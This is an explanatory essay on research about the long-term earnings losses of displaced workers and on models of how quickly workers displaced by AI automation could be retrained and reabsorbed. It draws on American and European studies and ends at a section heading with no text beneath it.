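In the best-known estimate, from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania lost an average of 25 percent of their pay in the long run. The 1992 working-paper version compares 9,568 people who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in the sample had worked for the same employer since at least 1974.

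Six years after a mass layoff, workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Their pay had started to fall behind about three years before they left, and by their last quarter in the job it was $1,000 below the expected level. Using only one year of earlier pay as the baseline would have missed nearly half of the loss. People who left firms that were not making deep cuts recovered within three to five years, probably because many of them had quit.

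Workers lost more if they had to switch to a different kind of work. After six years, factory workers who found another factory job were earning 18 to 20 percent less than expected, and it made little difference whether they stayed in the same detailed industry. Those who left manufacturing were earning 38 percent less than expected.

Losses also depended on where workers lived. Long-term losses were $700 a quarter larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in 1982 and 1983, than around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 percent. A Pittsburgh steelworker might have avoided that part of the loss by moving. But Jacobson and colleagues calculate that the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state had had Philadelphia's labor market. Philadelphia's economy was not booming, so this may understate how much a strong labor market would have helped.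 Still, a large part of the loss seems to come from losing a particular job, wherever the worker lives.

The sample includes only people with some pay in Pennsylvania every year. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never appeared in the state's pay records again, because they had retired, moved away, started working for themselves or stopped working. The 25 percent figure therefore leaves out people who did well by moving to another state and those who never found another job.

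### Losing a job in a good year or a bad one

Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008, so they could compare layoffs in different economic conditions. Their main results cover men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff while the economy was growing earned 25 percent less than expected, and those laid off in a recession earned 39 percent less. Between 10 and 20 years later, the gap was still about 10 percent for men laid off during growth and 15 to 20 percent for those laid off in a recession.

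To add up the losses over 20 years, Davis and von Wachter calculated their present value, which gives less weight to money lost later:

present value = sum over years s = 1 to 20 of (loss in year s) / 1.05^(s − 1)

A loss of $10,000 in the eleventh year counts as about $6,100, because $6,100 invested today at 5 percent above inflation would grow to $10,000 in ten years.

The table applies the study's averages to a worker who earned $60,000 a year. It assumes that the worker resembles the men in the study and loses earnings in proportion to earlier pay. It leaves out taxes and unemployment benefits. The last column gives the constant yearly loss over 20 years that would have the same present value, although actual losses are largest at the start.

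| National unemployment rate at the time of the layoff | Loss in years of earlier pay | Present value of the loss on $60,000 | Equal yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $63,600 | $4,900 |
| 5 to 5.9% | 1.56 | $93,600 | $7,200 |
| 6 to 6.9% | 1.58 | $94,800 | $7,200 |
| 7 to 7.9% | 2.07 | $124,200 | $9,500 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,200 | $12,900 |

Losing the same job when the labor market is weakest instead of strongest costs this worker an extra $105,600. The table uses the national unemployment rate, so moving to another state would have avoided at most part of this loss. The table is therefore more relevant to job losses that happen everywhere at once than the comparison between Pittsburgh and Philadelphia is.

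The bottom row is the least certain. Unemployment was at 8 percent or more for only about two of the 26 years of layoffs, in the deep recession of the early 1980s. Part of the difference may reflect who lost their jobs then rather than how few employers were hiring. Unemployment explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses from one year's layoffs to the next.

Women lost slightly less than men on average, 1.5 years of earlier pay compared with 1.7, but those who lost their jobs in recessions lost 3.3 years.

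### Out of work, or working for less

A displaced worker can lose earnings by being out of work or by earning less in a new job. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) separates these two losses for seven European countries, using the same definitions in each. It matches every displaced worker with a similar person in the same industry who had not lost a job in a mass layoff.

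| Effect five years after the job loss | Yearly earnings | Chance of having a job, in percentage points | Daily wage of those in work | Share of the wage loss due to lower-paying employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −11% | −4 | −8% | 51% |
| Denmark | −12% | −4 | −4% | 44% |
| France | −12% | −6 | −7% | 68% |
| Austria | −22% | −9 | −12% | 57% |
| Portugal | −24% | −17 | −5% | about 100% |
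| Italy | −28% | −18 | −7% | 49% |
| Spain | −33% | −16 | −17% | 35% |

Earnings losses were more than twice as large in southern Europe as in Scandinavia, mainly because fewer people found work again. Of the workers displaced in Spain, Italy and Portugal in 2010, between 15 and 25 percent had not worked again five years later. Women were especially likely to leave work for good. Differences in the age, pay or industry of displaced workers explain little of the gap between countries.

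These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones, because Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at the same firm throughout, an unusually fortunate group. When Bertheau and colleagues required their comparison workers to stay with one employer, the estimated losses as much as doubled. Davis and von Wachter found a smaller effect, with estimated losses falling by about a quarter when the comparison group included people who left their jobs for other reasons.

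The last column of the table concerns employer premiums. Some employers pay everyone more than other firms would pay the same people. If workers' pay typically rises 10 percent when they join a bank and falls 10 percent when they leave, the bank pays a premium of about 10 percent. Bertheau and colleagues estimated each employer's premium from the pay of people who changed jobs, excluding the displaced workers. They then calculated how much lower the premium was at displaced workers' new employers.

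In Portugal, the loss of employer wage premiums accounted for the whole fall in wages. A Portuguese worker could have the same skills and still earn less because the new employer paid everyone less. The evidence for this effect is weaker in the United States. Bertheau and colleagues cite research by Marta Lachowska and others, which found that lost premiums mattered little in Washington State during the Great Recession.

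### A step down to a lower-paying occupation

In the United States, much of the lasting loss falls on people who move to a lower-paying occupation. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2021) used a national survey of 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job since the early 1980s and found another. About 45 to 67 percent had changed occupation, depending on how finely the survey divided occupations. Relative to their old pay, people who moved to a lower-paying occupation earned about 13 percent less per week than those who stayed in their occupation. People who moved to a higher-paying occupation did about as well as those who stayed.

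In a second survey, which followed people from 1968 to 1997, workers who changed occupation earned 42 percent less at first and about 10 percent less ten years later. Those who stayed in their occupation earned 21 percent less at first but only 6 percent less a year later, and after that Huckfeldt could not distinguish their loss from zero.

This is hard to reconcile with the Pennsylvania study, in which even workers who stayed in the same industry had lasting earnings losses of around 20 percent. One possible reason is that workers can change occupation while staying in the same industry, as when a machinist becomes a cleaner at another machine shop. The Pennsylvania workers had also spent longer with their employers and lost their jobs in a harsher period.

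We also can't be sure that changing occupation causes the whole difference. People who fail to get back into their old occupation may be weaker candidates who would have earned less in any job. Huckfeldt argues that employers become choosier in recessions, so some people who would normally get a skilled job have to apply for less skilled ones. In his data, a recession raised the share of displaced workers who moved down to less skilled work from about 27 percent to about 30 percent. Among workers displaced more than two years earlier, those who moved down also had larger earnings losses if they had lost their jobs in a recession.

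### When the old occupation has changed

Technology can push people out of an occupation that still has plenty of jobs. Suppose a bookkeeper has used the same software at one firm for 15 years. The firm has no reason to replace the bookkeeper, but every other bookkeeping vacancy requires experience with programs the bookkeeper has never used. If the firm closes, the bookkeeper may have to take a lower-paying job.

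Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure how far computer and software requirements had spread within each occupation, as they explain in a plain summary of the same title. Workers displaced from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most, and the effect came from people who left those occupations.

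Their online appendix sets out a simple model of the process. Suppose a share π of displaced workers no longer qualify for their old occupation and take a pay cut of η in another. The rest qualify for the upgraded jobs and gain γ. Then

average change in pay = (1 − π) × γ − π × η

If 40 percent of displaced workers no longer qualify for their old occupation and take a 30 percent pay cut, while the rest gain 10 percent, the average change in pay is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 percent. Average pay for displaced workers falls whenever the share who no longer qualify, π, is greater than γ / (γ + η), where γ is the gain and η is the pay cut. In this example, that threshold is 25 percent. New technology can therefore raise pay in an occupation while making job loss more costly for the people in it.

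The occupations in which computer requirements grew fastest did not, on average, shrink as a share of employment. The 45 percent therefore describes occupations that changed rather than disappeared, and it doesn't show what happens to people whose work a machine has taken over. It does suggest that AI could hurt people who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. If most law firms come to expect paralegals to supervise AI tools, a paralegal whose firm goes bankrupt may struggle to find another job.

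### People displaced from shrinking occupations

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published an analysis of workers whose occupations had shrunk because of technology. They identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven declines in each decade since 1980, then used government surveys to follow more than 20,000 people in two groups, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*).

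Workers displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their initial loss of real earnings was more than 3 percent larger. Over the next ten years, their earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, someone earning $60,000 whose pay would have grown by 20 percent to $72,000 without displacement would reach about $66,000, or $69,000 if displaced from another occupation. The bank's economists attribute this mainly to people moving into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with other people.

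These losses look small next to those that Davis and von Wachter found. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, describes the initial loss for other displaced workers as negligible. The losses are probably smaller because Goldman measured pay only after people had found new jobs, which leaves out the months they were out of work, and did not limit its sample to long-serving employees in mass layoffs. The comparison between the two kinds of displaced workers is therefore more useful than the size of the losses.

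Among workers displaced by technology, those who were younger, had been to college or lived in cities had cumulative earnings losses about half as large as the rest. They changed occupation more readily and often moved into more analytical work. Retraining was also associated with slightly better results. Workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade, equal to a fifth of the gap in wage growth between technology-displaced workers and those who were never displaced. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again.

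Goldman concludes that young graduates may cope better with AI than many people fear. Davis and von Wachter's results by age suggest that whether they do depends on the state of the labor market. The table shows men's losses as a share of what they would have earned without the layoff. The losses are measured over 20 years for the two younger groups, 15 years for men in their forties and 10 years for men in their fifties.

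| Age at the layoff | Loss if the economy was growing | Loss if it was in recession |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| 31 to 40 | 6.5% | 16.0% |
| 41 to 50 | 15.1% | 21.9% |
| 51 to 60 | 23.1% | 31.1% |

When the economy was growing, men in their twenties lost about half as much in earnings as men in their forties, much as Goldman found. In recessions the younger men lost just as much as the older men, so being young seems to help mostly when employers are hiring.

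Goldman also found that recessions put technology-displaced workers at a greater disadvantage compared with other displaced workers. The gap widened by about three weeks of unemployment, 5 percentage points in the risk of losing work again, and 5 percentage points in the risk of leaving the labor force.

### If other employers are cutting the same jobs

In all of these studies, displaced workers looked for work while many other employers were still hiring people like them. Five years after a layoff, Pennsylvanians from finance and services had lost about $2,500 a year, while those from steel and other primary metals had lost $11,200. Service employers were expanding in the 1980s, while steelmakers were closing mills across the region. AI threatens insurers' office jobs more than steelworkers' jobs, but the office workers it displaces could be in a position more like that of the steelworkers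 in the 1980s.

For a rough estimate based on Huckfeldt's results, suppose displaced workers who change occupation have a lasting earnings loss of 10 percent and those who stay have none. The average lasting loss is then 5 percent if half of displaced workers change occupation, and 9 percent if AI shrinks the occupation everywhere and 90 percent have to change. It would be higher still if so many people entered the same few occupations that pay fell there.

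The standard method could also miss part of the harm, because it compares displaced workers with people who kept their jobs. If AI lowered pay by 30 percent for displaced workers and by 10 percent for those who kept their jobs, the estimated loss would be only 20 percent. A smaller version of this problem occurred in Pennsylvania, where people who kept their jobs at firms with mass layoffs fell behind workers elsewhere. Comparing displaced workers with these former colleagues reduced the estimated loss by about a fifth.

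Pay can fall without any layoffs. On the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, MIT researcher Neil Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of their job, knowing the streets, so many more people could do it. The number of drivers rose and their wages fell. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compare the text of patents with job tasks and find a similar risk more widely. Technology that replaces labor predicts lower earnings for existing workers, as well as more job loss. Technology that assists workers also predicts losses, mainly for older or highly paid workers.

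How much a displaced worker loses may depend most on how high unemployment goes. In Davis and von Wachter's data, the loss is about 1.6 years of earlier pay when national unemployment is 5 percent, and each extra percentage point adds about 0.23 years. If that relationship held at 15 percent unemployment, the loss would be 3.9 years of pay, or $234,000 for a worker who earned $60,000 a year. This is only an extrapolation, because no year in their data comes close to 15 percent.

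Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects a much milder outcome. He thinks AI will displace about 9 percent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, and that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point in any single year. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so one such rise would leave it below 5 percent, where a displaced worker who earned $60,000 a year loses $63,600 on average. Several such rises in a row would push unemployment into the range where the same worker loses $90,000 or more.

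## How fast displaced workers can be reabsorbed

The faster AI displaces workers, the harder it is for all of them to find other work. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) keeps the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only how long it takes. In his model, retraining and job placement can move only a limited number of displaced workers into new work each year. When people lose their jobs faster than that, a queue forms, and some of those waiting leave the labor force for good.

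### From adoption to displacement

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most potential users have them. Levy Yeyati describes this S-shaped path with

yearly growth in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation completed so far, from 0 to 1, and κ (kappa) sets the speed. Automation grows fastest when a is 0.5. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes (2 × ln 9) / κ years, or about 4.4 / κ, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 14.6 years if κ is 0.30 and 4.4 years if κ is 1.

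The share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year is

displacement per year = i × κ × a × (1 − a)

where i is the share of all work that AI eventually takes over. Levy Yeyati sets i at 35 percent and starts with a tenth of the automation already done. Because a × (1 − a) is never more than one quarter, displacement peaks at i × κ / 4.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.30 | 1 |
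| Years from 10 to 90 percent | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Years until displacement peaks | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Peak displacement, percent of the workforce per year | 2.6 | 8.75 |
| Total displaced, percent of the workforce | 31.5 | 31.5 |

With 160 million American jobs, displacement would peak at about 4.2 million workers a year on the slow path and 14 million on the fast one. Employers currently displace about 2.5 million a year for all reasons.

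### A limit on how many can be retrained

Retraining needs instructors, places on courses and people who help with the job search, and it takes time to add more of them. Levy Yeyati represents this limit with

completions per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρ × U / Z))

U is the number of displaced workers in the queue, and Z is adjustment capacity, the largest number who can move into new work in a year. Both are shares of the workforce. The constant e is about 2.718, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people would finish without crowding. He sets ρ at 1.26 per year, or an average of nine and a half months, based on records of how quickly displaced workers completed federally funded training and were then in work.

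Adding people to a short queue raises completions by almost as much as it would at the uncrowded rate, but as the queue grows, completions level off near Z however many people join. The table applies the formula to Levy Yeyati's main scenario, in which capacity is 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, equal to the peak of the slow path.

| Queue, percent of the workforce | Completions per year, percent of the workforce | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
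|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 year |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 years |
| 20 | 2.6 | 7.6 years |

On either path, 28 percent of the workforce loses its jobs as adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent. If that rise takes 14.6 years, the system could process up to 38 percent of the workforce in that time. If it takes 4.4 years, the system could process at most 11.5 percent, so at least 16 percent of the workforce would still be waiting or would have given up.

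### Giving up

People in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labor force with support such as disability insurance or early retirement. They take it if they value the benefits and free time more than staying in the queue. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because the wait for a job is longer, and the job may pay less by then because other retrained workers are entering the same occupations. In the model, the occupations where AI does not displace workers start with 65 percent of the workforce. If retrained workers equal to another 10 percent join them, pay there falls by about 9 percent.

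On the slow path, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, compared with 26.0 percent on the fast path. Out of 50 million displaced Americans, that is about 4 million people on the slow path and 13 million on the fast path.

Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that it would reproduce the 8.0 percent, which is the share of people who had stopped looking for work in a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced workers. That share ranged from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those aged 55 or over. Only the increase to 26.0 percent is a result of the model, and it depends on how strongly people react when waiting becomes less worthwhile. He bases the strength of that reaction on the extension of unemployment benefits around the Great Recession. Ten extra weeks of benefits lowered the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would leave the labor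 force from about 9 percent to about 8.5 percent. He assumes that a quarter of such departures are permanent.

### Is the speed worth it?

Fast adoption also has a benefit, because the country gets AI's extra output sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the gain in productivity would have to be for the benefit to match the extra cost:

break-even gain = (extra cost of people leaving + extra cost of waiting) / extra benefit from getting the gain sooner

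The break-even gain is a single rise in the level of labor productivity between the start and full adoption, not a yearly growth rate. For market output, people leaving the labor force contribute 8.1 percentage points and waiting contributes 3.8, for a total of 12.0 percent after rounding. The figure for welfare is lower because people outside the labor force can use their time for other things. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58 percent of the lost earnings, based on an experiment in which job applicants chose between different wages and hours. Only 42 percent of the cost of leaving therefore counts, and the break-even gain is 0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 = 7.2 percent.

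He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of how much AI raises productivity: 1.4 percent, based on the hours that workers report saving, and 4.1 and 9.4 percent, the low and high cases from a 2024 OECD study. Only the highest would justify the fast path on welfare grounds, and none would justify it on market output. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so the true gain could be larger than all three. But more capable AI would probably also take over more work, which would raise the threshold. If AI eventually automates 45 percent of work instead of 35, the break-even gain for welfare rises to 9.9 percent.

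Capacity matters about as much:

| Adjustment capacity, percent of the workforce per year | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The break-even gain falls again in the last row because so many workers give up and leave even on the slow path that speeding up adds less harm. With capacity of 1.31 percent, for example, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast one. A low break-even gain can therefore mean either that the system absorbs most displaced workers even on the fast path, or that it fails to absorb many of them even on the slow one.

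### The cost to everyone else in the queue

Suppose 5 percent of the workforce is waiting. Each person completes retraining at a rate of 0.48 per year, including someone who has just joined. But one more person raises total completions by only

ρ × e^(−ρ × U / Z) = 1.26 × 0.09 = 0.11 per year

because the system is nearly full. About three-quarters of the newcomer's chance of finishing comes at the expense of people who would otherwise have finished sooner.

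Levy Yeyati adds up this harm over the whole transition. At the peak of the slow path, displacing one more worker costs society 2.51 years of average earnings, after allowing for the value of time outside work. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and other people in the queue bear the remaining 1.29, or about $95,000 at the study's average earnings of $1,420 a week. Doubling capacity reduces the cost to others to 0.31 years of earnings, and halving capacity raises it to 1.85.

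An employer that replaces a claims processor with AI doesn't pay the cost this imposes on others. Waiting five years would cut that cost from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.46, saving about $61,000. Because the saving goes to other people, even an employer that fully compensated its own displaced workers would sometimes automate when the cost to others is highest.

Some evidence suggests that helping one job seeker can hurt another. Levy Yeyati cites a randomized experiment by Bruno Crépon and others in which assistance for some job seekers displaced others who had not received it. But they were competing for the same jobs, which is different from competing for places on a course.

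### What the result depends on

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers who can be reabsorbed each year. Levy Yeyati's main scenario assumes it is 4.2 million. The main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, less than 1 percent of that number. Most displaced workers find jobs without formal training, so his figure is meant to cover every route back to work. Capacity in this broad sense depends largely on how many employers are hiring, so it would shrink in a recession and grow in a boom, but the model keeps it constant. The model also leaves out the 2.5 million people a year who already lose their jobs for other reasons and would presumably compete for the same openings.

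The break-even gain for welfare falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent if capacity grows by 5 percent a year, and is 7.4 percent with a different formula for the queue. It rises slightly, to between 7.7 and 8.0 percent, if other occupations can absorb workers more easily, perhaps because people who leave the labor force then give up better-paid jobs.

How much work is eventually automated makes a much larger difference. If it is 25 percent of all work, the break-even gain is 3.8 percent. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace 9 percent of workers, which is far below 25 percent. If all of them were displaced on the fast path, displacement would peak at 0.09 × 1 / 4, or 2.25 percent of the workforce a year, which is within the capacity of the main scenario. The queue is therefore a serious problem only if AI displaces a large part of the workforce, or if capacity is much lower than Levy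 Yeyati assumes.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Even without a queue, automation can be too fast for the people it displaces. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers whose pay falls when firms automate their occupation. These workers can change occupation only occasionally, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose 18 percent of their productivity when they switch. Because their income eventually recovers in part, they would like to borrow in the meantime, but many cannot.

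A firm that can borrow at 2 percent interest values $1,000 this year the same as $1,020 next year. A displaced worker who is behind on the rent might give up $1,500 next year for $1,000 now. Automation reduces displaced workers' income early in the transition, when they need it most, while much of the extra output comes later. Firms ignore how much more these workers value income now, so they automate sooner than they would if they took it into account.

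Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the decline of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Without intervention, half of the automation is complete after 16 years. The best policy slows automation with a tax, so that reaching the halfway point takes 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent, reaches about 7 percent after a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Under this policy, displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, but the overall gain is 0.20 percent.

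These effects are modest, but routine work declined slowly. In Levy Yeyati's slow path, a tenth of the automation is done at the start and half is done after 7.3 years. His fast path reaches half after 2.2 years. Beraja and Zorzi found that slowing automation produced larger gains when the wage gap between the two groups of workers opened faster than it did in the data.

If the government could give displaced workers enough money when they needed it, there would be no reason to slow automation on these grounds. But helping them as much as the tax does would cost about $19,000 per worker, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. Beraja and Zorzi add that slowing automation may not require a net tax on it, because governments often subsidize investment in machines and could temporarily reduce those subsidies.

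*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason why firms might automate too much, which is that displaced workers spend less. In a market with ten equal firms, a firm that lays off a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a tenth of the lost sales, so every firm automates more than would be best for all ten. A monopoly doesn't have this problem because it bears all of the lost sales. The paper's main model assumes that firm owners spend nothing in the industry, which probably overstates the lost sales.

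### Taxing automation or slowing technology

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also favor a temporary tax on automation but find no benefit from slower technical progress. Suppose an AI system can do a $50,000 job for $49,000. A 3 percent tax makes it more expensive than the worker, so the firm keeps the worker and society loses only $1,000 of savings. If the system costs $20,000 instead, the firm still buys it and pays $600 in tax, which the government can give to people who need it. If slower progress had made that system 3 percent more expensive, the firm would still pay the extra $600, but the government wouldn't receive it.

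Lehr and Restrepo use their model to estimate how quickly workers moved on after two past shocks, based on how long their earnings stayed low. Only 2.7 percent of affected workers a year left routine jobs, and only 1.8 percent a year left industries exposed to Chinese imports. At these rates, half of the workers would still be in routine jobs after 26 years, and half would still be in the exposed industries after 38 years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1 percent no earlier than 2020.

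Levy Yeyati's figure of nine and a half months is much shorter, but the two figures measure different things, since someone can complete a course and find a job long before their earnings recover. His figure also comes from people who chose to train, who may find work unusually quickly. If earnings take decades to recover even without crowding, adding course places will remove only part of the harm.

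The studies also disagree about slower technology because only Levy Yeyati's model makes a displaced worker's chance of finding new work depend on how many others are looking. Without that link, as in Lehr and Restrepo's model, spreading out the job losses does not shorten anyone's wait. Which model is more accurate depends on whether displaced workers really reduce each other's chances, which is more likely when AI displaces people from similar jobs across the whole country at once.

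Colombia's government cut effective tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years from 1990, which was too fast according to Lehr and Restrepo's framework. They estimate that workers left the affected industries at a rate of 3 percent a year and that the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place in 2000. The sudden cut would have made sense only if workers could leave at about 20 percent a year.

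### Waiting for a new generation

Sometimes the people who lose from a new technology never move into new kinds of work, and the workforce changes only as young people replace them. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the spread of electricity and assembly lines after 1900 with the spread of computers and communication technology after 1980, using American census data on men.

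After 1900, employment grew quickly in the occupations most closely tied to manufacturing, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose within ten years, but their share of employment did not start to grow until after 2000. Over 40 years, that share grew about half as much as the share of manufacturing-related occupations had in the earlier period, almost entirely because of younger workers. Because pay rose first, employers must have wanted more of these workers well before enough people could do the jobs.

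Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. The tasks in the growing manufacturing occupations were much like those in other jobs at the time, whereas the tasks in computer-intensive occupations were quite different. This is not the only possible explanation, because other things also changed over the century and the researchers had to use modern descriptions of occupations for 1900. Still, it suggests that how quickly workers displaced by AI find new jobs will depend on what the growing occupations require. A 50-year-old payroll clerk may adapt quickly if employers want people to check AI's bookkeeping, but probably not if the new jobs are in nursing or electrical work.

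Retirement alone is too slow to offset peak job losses on either of Levy Yeyati's paths. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Retirements from the 35 percent of jobs that AI takes over would then equal about 0.9 percent of the workforce a year. That is a third of peak displacement on the slow path and a tenth on the fast one.

### Adjustment after trade shocks

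Economists have a longer record of estimating how quickly workers change industry when trade policy changes. In *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* (2008), Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren inferred the cost of moving between six broad American industries from how often workers moved and how little pay affected their moves. The average cost was several times a year's wages. They then simulated the sudden removal of a tariff, which cut the price of manufactured goods by 30 percent.

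Manufacturing's share of workers fell from 25 to 16 percent, mostly within 8 years. That is a little over 1 percent of the workforce a year, less than half the peak rate on Levy Yeyati's slow path. Real wages in manufacturing fell 22 percent at first, but recovered to within 2.5 percent of their old level as workers left.

*A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization* (Riker and Swanson, 2016) summarizes later work of the same kind. All the times in the table come from simulations based on estimated moving costs.

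| Study | Country | Simulated change | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren | United States | Cheaper manufactured goods | Mostly complete in 8 years |
| Artuç, Lederman and Porto | United States | Cheaper food and textiles | 2 years |
| Dix-Carneiro | Brazil | Cheaper high-tech goods | About 9 years |
| Ashournia | Denmark | Global competition in manufacturing | Half complete in 7 years |

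The two American estimates differ by a factor of four. The faster one comes from a simpler model that uses only industry totals and in which moving costs 2.2 years' wages, compared with more than six in the other. In Brazil, adjustment takes much longer than nine years if machines and buildings can't easily move to growing industries, and the delay reduces the potential gain from trade by 11 to 26 percent. Riker and Swanson also report a model of US states by Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, in which Chinese imports raised American welfare by only 0.2 percent in the short run but 6.7 percent in the long run.

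These figures are similar to the five to seven years that Blanchard and Katz estimated for local unemployment to return to normal. All of these estimates assume that most of the economy is healthy. In the simulation by Artuç and colleagues, manufacturing workers could gain from losing their tariff, because real wages rose in every other industry and they might move to one later. They lost out when the researchers assumed that people care less about the future. A shock that lowered pay in many industries at once would remove most of the benefit of being able to move. The model also has no unemployment. Workers leave their jobs by choice, so it leaves out people who are laid off and have nowhere to go.

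### How assumed mobility changes the result

Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, show how much a model's results depend on its assumptions about workers moving between industries. They simulate 163 industries in 49 countries and regions, with productivity in digital industries, such as computing and telecommunications, rising by 35 percent over ten years. Digital industries then offer higher pay, and workers gradually move into them, more easily from industries that use similar inputs.

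To measure how much movement is still needed, they calculate for each industry

labor gap = hours worked × (1 − industry wage / average wage)

An industry with 1,000 hours of work that pays 10 percent above average has a gap of −100 hours, meaning it would attract about 100 more hours if workers could move freely. One that pays 10 percent below average has a gap of +100 hours.

If nobody can change industry, the positive gaps in the United States add up to 0.5–0.7 percent of employment after 15 years. If workers can change industry quickly, the gaps almost disappear. In Germany, they fall only from 1.0–1.3 percent to about 0.5–0.6 percent. When workers can't change industry, digital industries in many countries have a shortage of hours equal to 8–10 percent of their employment.

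The gaps show where people might be at risk if their industry shrank and they could not move. They do not measure unemployment, because the model fixes the total amount of work in each country and nobody in it loses a job to automation. The small totals are therefore weak evidence that AI's effects will be mild, but the contrast between the two cases is a reason to be careful with any forecast that assumes workers will move.

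### How fast is AI spreading?

Levy Yeyati cites research by Alexander Bick and others which found that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. The Census Bureau's figure for business use, 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, allows a rough comparison with his two paths. If the share rose steadily from 17 to 20 percent over those six months, and every business eventually uses AI, then

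κ = ln[(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.17 / 0.83)] / 0.5 = 0.40

and going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 11 years. Starting from 18 percent instead of 17 would make it 17 years, so a difference of one point in a survey changes the answer a lot. On the fast path, however, the share would have risen from 17 to about 25 percent in six months, which is well outside the range the survey found.

Business use of AI is a poor guide to displacement. A firm that uses AI to draft letters counts as a user even if it employs as many people as before, while a firm that adopted AI early may later replace most of its claims staff in a single year. Limits on computing power could slow the replacement of staff more than the spread of AI use. Levy Yeyati starts from a point where a tenth of the eventual automation is done, which would mean that AI had already taken over 3.5 percent of all work, equivalent to more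 than 5 million American jobs. Yet in September 2026 Fed governor Michael Barr still saw no material effect of AI on the labor market. Displacement may therefore be less far along the curve than AI use, at a stage where it is still hard to tell a slow path from a fast one.

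## When employers stop hiring instead of laying off

Most research on past shocks follows people who lost a job. But an employer that needs fewer workers can often avoid layoffs by not replacing the people who leave. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims processors, 20 percent of them quit or retire each year, and it hires 200 replacements. The number of processors then stays the same, because

workers next year = workers this year × (1 − share who leave) + new hires

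If AI lets the insurer hire only 150 people a year, it has 950 processors after one year and 878 after three. The number eventually settles at 150 / 0.2 = 750, so a quarter of the jobs disappear without layoffs. But an insurer that wants to cut more than 20 percent of its processors in a year has to lay people off.

The loss falls on the people the insurer would have hired. Counts of displaced workers miss them, and many can't claim unemployment insurance because eligibility depends on past earnings. They can still move, choose another occupation, wait or give up looking, but moving or changing occupation only works if another employer is hiring.

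### Few layoffs and few openings

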